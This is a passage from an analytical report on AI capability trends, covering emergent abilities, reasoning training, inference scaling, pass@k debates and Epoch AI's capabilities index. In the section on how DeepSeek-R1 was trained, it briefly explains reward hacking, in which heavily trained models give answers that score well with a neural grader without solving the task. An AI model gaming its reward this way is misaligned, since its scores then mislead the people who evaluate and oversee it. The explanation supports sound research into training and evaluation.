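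Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) takes this middle position, comparing a model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump rises steadily, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. The post argues that many real tasks have such hurdles because they need a long series of correct steps, and that nobody may know how to divide a task into predictable steps before solving it. The leap can be hard to forecast even if every component improves smoothly.

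Other evidence challenges the scoring explanation. Wei points to tasks, such as transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where performance jumps even with partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their average error in predicting text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the models stayed at chance level until that error fell below a threshold, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

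On multiple-choice tests, a smoother scoring rule may not always reveal a smooth trend. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises predictably with training compute, but the trend becomes less predictable once that probability is compared with those of the wrong options. On one science test, scores correlated strongly with compute for about 90% of questions before that comparison and about 40% after it. Continuous scoring did not restore the lost predictability.

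*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes such leaps to chance differences between training runs, an explanation neither side had considered. The researchers trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting point at each size, and tested them on sums longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose fairly smoothly with size, apart from a sudden start at a minimum capacity. But laboratories usually train one model at each size, so a chart of their scores shows a leap when the next model happens to land in the successful group. The two groups remained visible under continuous scoring, so the leap reflects a real difference between individual models. The evidence comes from small models and from larger ones that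 the researchers had partly reset, so it is unclear how often this happens when leading models are trained.

The dispute matters for reasoning models because their answers depend on long chains of steps. Suppose each problem takes 20 steps and a chat model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would solve 12% of the problems. If reasoning training taught it to notice and repair half its mistakes, it would get 95% of the steps right and solve 36% of the problems. Its success rate would triple without any new knowledge of the subject. Real errors are not independent, so the exact numbers mean little, but a modest gain in reliability can produce a large gain in scores.

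### What solved tasks still reveal

Once a test is saturated, the way models solved its tasks might still help distinguish them by ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a study by researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions, tests this on past models. For each half-year, the researchers used the models of the previous half-year as a reference group and counted a question as saturated if the group's three best models had all solved it. They then tried to predict the ability of newer models from their transcripts on saturated questions they had answered correctly. The researchers checked these predictions against the models' ability on the remaining, harder questions, which they measured using item response theory.

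The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed more ability. Its average squared error was 0.26 for models from late 2025 and early 2026, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. Methods based on text length and style, or on scoring one transcript at a time, did not do significantly better than the baseline.

The baseline is easy to beat, though. It gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, but new models are usually better. A simple forecast from the trend would have been a fairer comparison. The improvement from pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

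The method failed badly on the first reasoning models in the sample, from early 2025. In mathematics, the judge's predictions for five of them were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4o and an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 is about 2.2 units on the study's scale. The average squared error was 6.20 for these reasoning models but 0.24 for three chat models from the same period. Removing the written-out reasoning from the transcripts cut the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar style may explain part of the error, but probably not all of it.

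Five models in one subject are a small sample, but a judge calibrated on chat models would have missed most of the advance in mathematics. The reasoning models' results on hard problems improved much more than the apparent quality of their solutions to easy ones.

### How much of the 2024 leap the S-curve explains

A leap in one score can come from steady progress or from a real acceleration, and the mock AIME scores show signs of both. The record rose from 1% to 10% over the 16 months to July 2024, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds, and then to 84% over the next nine months, a gain of 3.9. The S-curve makes the first rise look almost flat on a chart of percentage scores, but even in log-odds the monthly pace nearly tripled. Some of that difference could come from the mix of questions. When scores are low, most of the right answers come from questions with low discrimination, which respond slowly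 to ability. Questions with higher discrimination have more influence in the middle of the score range.

The ability estimates from the LASR Labs study are a better guide because they adjust for difficulty and discrimination. In mathematics, the ability of the best model in the sample rose by 0.7 units from early to late 2024, 1.5 in the next half-year, when reasoning models entered the sample, and 0.9 in the half-year after that. In science the gains were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. The largest gain in both subjects came with the reasoning models, which is hard to explain by the S-curve alone. The sample had only eight models per half-year and left out OpenAI's o1, so it describes the leading models only roughly.

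Epoch AI also looked for acceleration on four scales with no fixed maximum, including one it built by applying item response theory to mathematics questions. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. On the fourth, which uses machine-learning tasks from the WeirdML benchmark, a constant rate of progress fit the data best, although only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models.

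## Controlled comparisons: what reasoning training and longer thinking add

Experiments that change fewer things at once come closer than score histories to separating the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers. They suggest that the training helps mostly by letting a model make good use of a longer answer.

### How the training works

The usual name for reasoning training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program checks the answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run in detail. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and turned it into a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step went as follows:

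1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another.
2. A program checked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Correct use of the tags also earned a reward.
3. The program compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
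4. An update to the network made the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, within limits that keep one update from changing the model too much.

The updated model then wrote new answers, and the cycle repeated. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58 (leaving the tags aside). If all 16 are wrong, all get zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. It also gives every step of an answer the same credit, so it reinforces any mistakes in an answer that happens to be correct, unless the same mistakes appear more often in wrong answers.

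Mathematics and programming suit this method because answers can be checked easily and exactly, and the checks are hard to game. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model under heavy training may learn to give answers that score well without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The company did use such graders to make the replies of the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later stage, because longer use led to reward hacking. Essays and business decisions have no answer key, which may be one reason the early gains were so large in competition mathematics.

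### One base model, before and after

Training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The model's size and pretraining stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise.

The answers did grow steadily longer during training, though, and when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, both the score and the average length jumped. The starting score is probably also too low. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no examples. Some of the 62-point gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the required format.

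The better-known comparison, between GPT-4o's 9% and o1's 74% on the same exam, controls for much less. The two models may also differ in pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and outsiders cannot separate the effects of those differences from that of reasoning training. The AI Index reports that o1 cost nearly six times as much as GPT-4o. This is probably the price per token, in which case the gap in cost per problem was even wider, since o1 also writes many more tokens.

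### Thinking switched on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a closer comparison, because the same model can answer with or without extended thinking. Even with thinking off, it did better in mathematics and science than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably its starting point. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that about half of the total improvement came from reasoning training and half from the extra tokens. But even with thinking off, the newer model's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so the half attributed to training includes some effect of longer answers.

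The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). On a chart of score against the logarithm of answer length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line. Ord used the line to estimate what the model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement over the older model is the gain from longer thinking.

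| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, answers were up to 30 times as long as the older model's. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a better starting point than Ord assumes, reasoning training added even less at equal length. A straight line cannot be accurate near 0% or 100%, but Ord also tried curves on the mock AIME, and longer thinking still added much more than the training did.

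More seriously, the split depends on the order of the calculation. Ord starts with the older model, adds the training while answers are short, then makes them longer. Lengthening the older model's answers first would probably help little, because that model had not learned to use thousands of extra tokens, and nearly all the credit would then go to the training. Ord acknowledges that the training taught the model to use longer chains. The 45 points on the mock AIME needed both the training and the longer answers, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

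### What more inference compute buys

Ord's straight lines are typical. Scores tend to rise by a roughly constant number of points each time inference compute grows tenfold, until they get near the ceiling.

Repeated attempts alone can produce the same pattern. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 99.4% over 100 attempts. Suppose a test has four equal groups of problems, and a model's chance of success per attempt is 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% on them. Its pass@k is 19% with 10 attempts, 43% with 100 and 68% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 25 points because the model becomes likely to solve the problems in roughly one more group.

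A straight line on such a chart is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons better than one that simply makes more attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* raises this problem with OpenAI's chart for o1, though it suggests that o1 probably does beat brute force. Repeated attempts also require a way to pick out the right answer. Test cases can do this for code, but a mathematics exam provides no equivalent, so the model has to find the right answer by checking its own work as it goes.

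In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that it keeps off the public internet. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 57 million tokens per puzzle and about 172 times the compute, so the score rose about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. Each additional puzzle o3 solved cost about $38,000.

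Token counts are a better guide than these dollar figures, which come from price lists and may be far from what OpenAI spent. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original cost of the six-sample run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for that run, although its stated price of $80 per million tokens gives about $8,900.

ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra compute, but it did not run GPT-4 at a comparable budget. Search built around GPT-4o had already raised the score from about 5% to over 40%, so an ordinary chat model with more compute could achieve a good part of the gain. OpenAI had also targeted the benchmark by training the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for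 comparison.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, since quick answers were more often correct. The released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat, with less compute and no direct training on the puzzles. Any of these differences could explain the drop.

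### Reliable or new?

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises that rate to 80%, the model's benchmark score rises sharply, even though it could already solve the problem. If reasoning training only ever did this, it would make existing abilities reliable without adding new ones.

Yue and colleagues tested this idea by comparing open models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics set, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard grade-school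 problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible.

They concluded that the training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In their tests, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, widened that range.

One reply is that these training runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more kinds of task. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on this series of models, describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of training, with average single-attempt gains of 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Yue and colleagues found single-attempt gains too, so these results don't settle whether longer training lets a model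 solve new problems. But the ProRL researchers argued that it had let their model solve some problems that the starting model failed even in many attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested that claim on the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. They allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. Out of about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance can make a rarely solved question look gained or lost, but should do so about equally in both directions.

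Results varied widely by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, which supports the claim of new ability. On a leg-counting task, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

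*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight training attempts right, its chance per attempt is probably around 12.5%, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model's answers on a few approaches and makes rarer ones, which other problems may need, less likely. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

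Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. Even standard training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but the average hid these gains because losses on other problems were larger. The findings of Yue and colleagues therefore hold for the usual training recipe but do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

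### Experiments where the starting knowledge is known

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. They therefore knew exactly what its pretraining data contained, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model. They then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens on the harder problems, but the model learned to combine several rules into one valid step. Before the reward training, it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

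They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the simplification of logic circuits. At the four levels where the long method does not fit within the token limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. This is the best evidence so far that the training can build procedures the starting model practically never produces. However, the token limit makes these problems hard. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved the circuits one rule at a time, and real reasoning models get higher limits than their predecessors.

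Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models of up to a billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Single-attempt scores rose throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. On easy puzzles, the reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it promoted some correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The better a model had predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, the better it played afterwards, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99.

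A model's earlier training also seems to limit which skills further training can combine. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included some two-part problems. A model trained only on the separate skills did not improve. *OMEGA* (2025) describes a similar limit in mathematics. After training, models often scored above 69% on single skills but stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise found that the shortcuts appeared only if pretraining had shown rules applied in sequence. Showing the same rules equally often in isolation was not enough.

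Some of the disagreement may come from when reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only made existing solutions more reliable when supervised fine-tuning came first.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that the length of training matters instead. In their mathematical model, training first makes answers that already work more likely, which narrows the range of answers. Once those answers can hardly become any more likely, training reaches rarer and better ones. Long training runs have not reliably followed this pattern. Chen and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on, and Wu and colleagues saw coverage on two mathematics tests rise midway and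 end below its starting level.

The dispute matters less for benchmark scores than for predictions. Most benchmarks count a single attempt, and most users have no program that picks the right answer out of 100. A rise in single-attempt success from 5% to 80% is therefore a large gain for them, even if the base model could already solve the same problems given enough attempts. For predictions, the concern is that if training can only draw out abilities the base model already has, its benefits end once the single-attempt score reaches the base model's pass@k. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. But none of these studies trained a model close to the size of the leading ones, so they may understate what the largest laboratories can do.

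### Was the gain a one-off purchase?

Ord thinks much of the progress from reasoning models will be hard to repeat. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training compute, so laboratories could multiply it by 10 or 100 before doubling the total. They can make that increase only once, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every use of the model. In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord concludes that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive AI progress, and therefore expects slower gains from compute.

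Falling prices weaken the cost argument. *Scaling inference*, a forum post written when o3's most expensive ARC-AGI runs were news, estimates that inference costs fall about tenfold a year. AI Index figures suggest a similar rate. The smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction, or about 12-fold a year. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size. However, MMLU was an easy target by 2024, and hard reasoning may not have become cheaper as fast. If costs fall tenfold a year, a model that thinks 30 times as long costs no more per answer after 18 months than its predecessor did at the start. Laboratories could then afford another 30-fold increase, and could keep making such increases as fast as falling prices allow.

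Cheaper models can also match expensive ones within a single generation. In ARC Prize's tests, o4-mini at its medium setting scored 42% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as o3 at its low setting. Both scored around 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where o4-mini cost $0.23 per puzzle and o3 cost $1.22.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to Ord's measure of cost. A model uses more tokens on longer jobs, just as a person needs more hours, so the post compares the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same job. If a model once did 15-minute jobs for 5% of the human price and now does eight-hour jobs for 5%, it costs 32 times as much per job but no more relative to a person. By that standard, a gain counts as the result of inference scaling only if it requires a rising share of the human price. The o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1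 scores clearly qualify, since the cheaper run cost 5 times the human price and the other cost 900 times.

Distillation also shifts some of the compute from running a model to training it. A laboratory can generate long chains of reasoning once, keep the correct ones, and train a smaller or faster model on them. DeepSeek did this with R1, and the distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues tested scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Its answers still contain long chains of reasoning, so the saving comes more from the model's smaller size than from shorter reasoning.

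Results since Ord wrote do not look like a slowdown. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of success rose tenfold in the eight months to July 2026 with the same minimal scaffold. A larger token budget also seems unable to explain most of the recent gains on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget for recent models from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points. The record, meanwhile, rose from 8% in January 2025 to the 74.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026. But the models of early 2025 probably used far fewer than 64,000 tokens, so longer thinking may have contributed more than 12 points.

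These results count against Ord's forecast more than against the explanation of the first gains, which came from a single pair of Claude models. Ord also describes an experiment that would test both, in which a model is given ten times as much reinforcement learning to see how the line of score against answer length changes. If the line moves up, the model has improved at every length, but if it only extends further to the right, the gain requires longer answers. Public models cannot provide a clean test because each new release also contains other improvements, and only the laboratories have the intermediate versions.

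## Composite indices: whether progress sped up in 2024

A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It can track progress for years because harder tests still distinguish between models after easier ones saturate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. The estimated size and date of that change depend a good deal on which models the analyst includes and which curves the analyst fits.

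### How the index links benchmarks

Ho and colleagues published the method in the Rosetta Stone paper in December 2025. Three of them work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. The method applies the S-curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable.

The links come from models that were run on several of the tests. For example, if an old model was run only on an easy test and a new model only on a hard one, two models released in between and run on both would link the two tests.

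| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | Not taken | −1 |
| Middle A | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| Middle B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not taken | 88% | 3.5 |

Setting the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale and converts its scores into abilities of −1, 1 and 2. The two middle models scored 5% and 27% on the hard test, and only a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2 fit those scores. On that curve, the new model's 88% corresponds to an ability of 3.5, which is 4.5 units above the old model's, although the two never took the same test. With only one middle model, many combinations of slope and difficulty would fit, so the scores would not determine the size of the gap.

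The real data are missing many more scores. After leaving out models with three or fewer scores, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so they found the rise in ability over time without assuming it.

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. A point has no meaning outside the index. The paper suggests measuring progress in multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. o1-mini was about halfway between those two models.

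Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data and reporting the range that contains 90% of the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because Epoch AI fixes their scores. Older models have scores on fewer of the tests that still matter, and their ranges are often wide. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a range from 120.8 to 130.1. The top of that range is level with the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 15 months later.

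On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explain 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, and the current selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Many of the scores come from outside testers who used different scaffolds and compute budgets, so a reasoning model's ability on this scale includes any gain from thinking for longer.

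### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI took 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The lines fit best with a break on 8 April 2024. The highest ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

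Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the models with and without a bend using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The model with a bend scored better on both. By the stricter measure, the data are about six times as probable with a bend as without. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the model with a bend scored better about 80% of the time on that measure and 90% on the other. This is decent evidence but far from conclusive, and 17 data points are few for finding a break. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

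Ho and colleagues had already found a break in the same month. Converted to ECI points, their slopes were about 8 a year before the break and 16 after, a speed-up of 1.95 times. The two findings are hardly independent, since they use nearly the same data and method. In Ho and colleagues' tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result should raise a prior probability of 50% only to about 72%. The speed-up in the historical data also fell just short of the doubling that the paper required for a detection.

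### How much depends on the endpoints

A simpler way to measure speed is to pick two models and divide the difference in their scores by the time between them, but the results vary enormously.

| From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17.7 |
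| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.9 |

The first row suggests that much of the more than fivefold speedup between the two middle rows comes from an unusually slow period after GPT-4. No released model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus did so by less than a point in February 2024.

GPT-4's score is also uncertain. In the data for the April 2024 break it is 125.8, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be 12 points a year if GPT-4 were at the bottom of that range, but at the top Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score below GPT-4, which is implausible to anyone who has used both models. Fitting a line through all the record-setters reduces the influence of any one score, but GPT-4 still has a large influence because there are so few records near it.

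### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning model

The estimated break falls five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and even the latest date in the estimate's 90% range, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before the release. Taken literally, this would mean that reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

Some of the discrepancy comes from the method. The two lines have to meet, so the fit cannot represent a sudden jump. If ability jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, the best pair of connected lines would bend upward before the jump, because a later bend would leave the fit far too low after the jump.

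Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning, and did not require the lines to meet. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A jump in September followed by faster growth can therefore appear as a bend in the spring.

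But progress in chat models had probably sped up as well. The 6 points a year is an average over a nearly flat year and a fast one. From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the record for models without reasoning rose by 0.3 points in nearly 12 months. In the next 12 months, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11.1 points. The estimated break also falls one day before the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, the first of several chat models that set new records within weeks of each other.

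The chat models of 2024 improved nearly as fast as the reasoning models that followed, which gained 14 points a year. Their developers may have used some of the same methods, since laboratories were using more reinforcement learning in general and the last of these chat models came out after o1. The improvement may instead reflect competitors catching up with GPT-4 and beginning to overtake it. The index cannot distinguish these explanations because it contains no information about how models were trained.

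The two analyses also cover different periods, which helps explain why one shows a gain of 8 points a year before the change and the other shows 6. The analysis with the bend starts in December 2021, so it includes the faster gains of 2022. The other starts with GPT-4, just before the flat year.

### A one-off jump or a faster rate

A level shift raises a trend line once, whereas a slope change makes it steeper from then on. The two can look alike for a few months, but the difference grows with time.

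Epoch AI's two trend lines show both a jump and a steeper slope. The old line, extended at 6.4 points a year (the unrounded rate), would have reached about 144 by June 2026. Adding only the 4.7-point jump would have put the record at about 148, lower than GPT-5's score from August 2025. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The steeper slope accounts for about three-quarters of the 18-point gap between the old line and the reasoning line in June 2026.

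This fits less well with the view that reasoning training produced a single gain than with Ord's argument that laboratories could increase reinforcement learning many times over before it became a large part of their costs. A series of one-off gains looks the same as a steeper slope until the gains run out, and a straight line through 21 months of records cannot show when that would happen.

Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups only roughly. It named seven early reasoning models, counted everything else up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, and counted every later release as reasoning, even chat models such as GPT-4.1. This matters less because the trend lines use only models that set a record, and none of those later chat models did. A more serious problem is that the non-reasoning line ends in February 2025. Extending it to 2026 is a guess, because nobody knows how chat models would score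 now if laboratories had kept putting most of their effort into them.

### Four scales and eight curves

Epoch AI's most thorough test was its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. Epoch AI used four measures of ability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- a mathematics index built from individual questions in MATH, FrontierMath, mock AIME papers and the MathArena competition results
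- an index built from WeirdML V2

The researchers fitted eight curves to each. The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest implied growth, where *t* is the number of years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A constant rate for each kind of model, with a possible jump between them |
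| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | A constant rate that changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that keeps rising, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by the same percentage each year |
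| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A rate that becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of models released afterwards. They then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison until the data ran out. Their main measure, which they chose in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

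A flurry of minor releases can look like faster progress, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only record-setters, and another kept only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the record day by day, either as a staircase or as a line drawn between records. All four led to the same broad conclusions. To see which curves fit nearly as well as the best one, the researchers also dropped one model or a tenth of the days and checked whether the ranking changed. They describe this check as approximate and do not treat it as a formal test.

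On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a curve with a constant rate of progress since 2023 predicted clearly worse than curves in which progress sped up. The best curve across the three measures treated reasoning models separately, giving them a one-off jump in ability and then improvement about two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study cannot establish the exact growth rate or rule out that progress sped up gradually instead of at a single point.

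The result is somewhat weaker than "three out of four" suggests. FrontierMath scores feed into both the ECI and the mathematics index, so those two partly measure the same thing. The cross-validation also shows only that the winning curve describes the change well in hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn through the records at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's results, even though progress did accelerate.

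A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, unlike the other three indices. A model gets five attempts to submit working code for each task and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up there because laboratories have not trained models for such restricted conditions. But there is so little data from before reasoning models that the analysis could easily have missed a real change. One index with so little early data is poor evidence against an acceleration, but it is the only one of the four somewhat outside the laboratories' main training targets.

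The researchers make a similar point about the other three measures, which are concentrated in mathematics and programming, fields that suit reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much. They also warn that "reasoning" is a loose label, because laboratories increased inference compute and reinforcement learning within the same few months.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic

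The debate has since moved to whether progress sped up again in late 2025, because AI now helps build its successors. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

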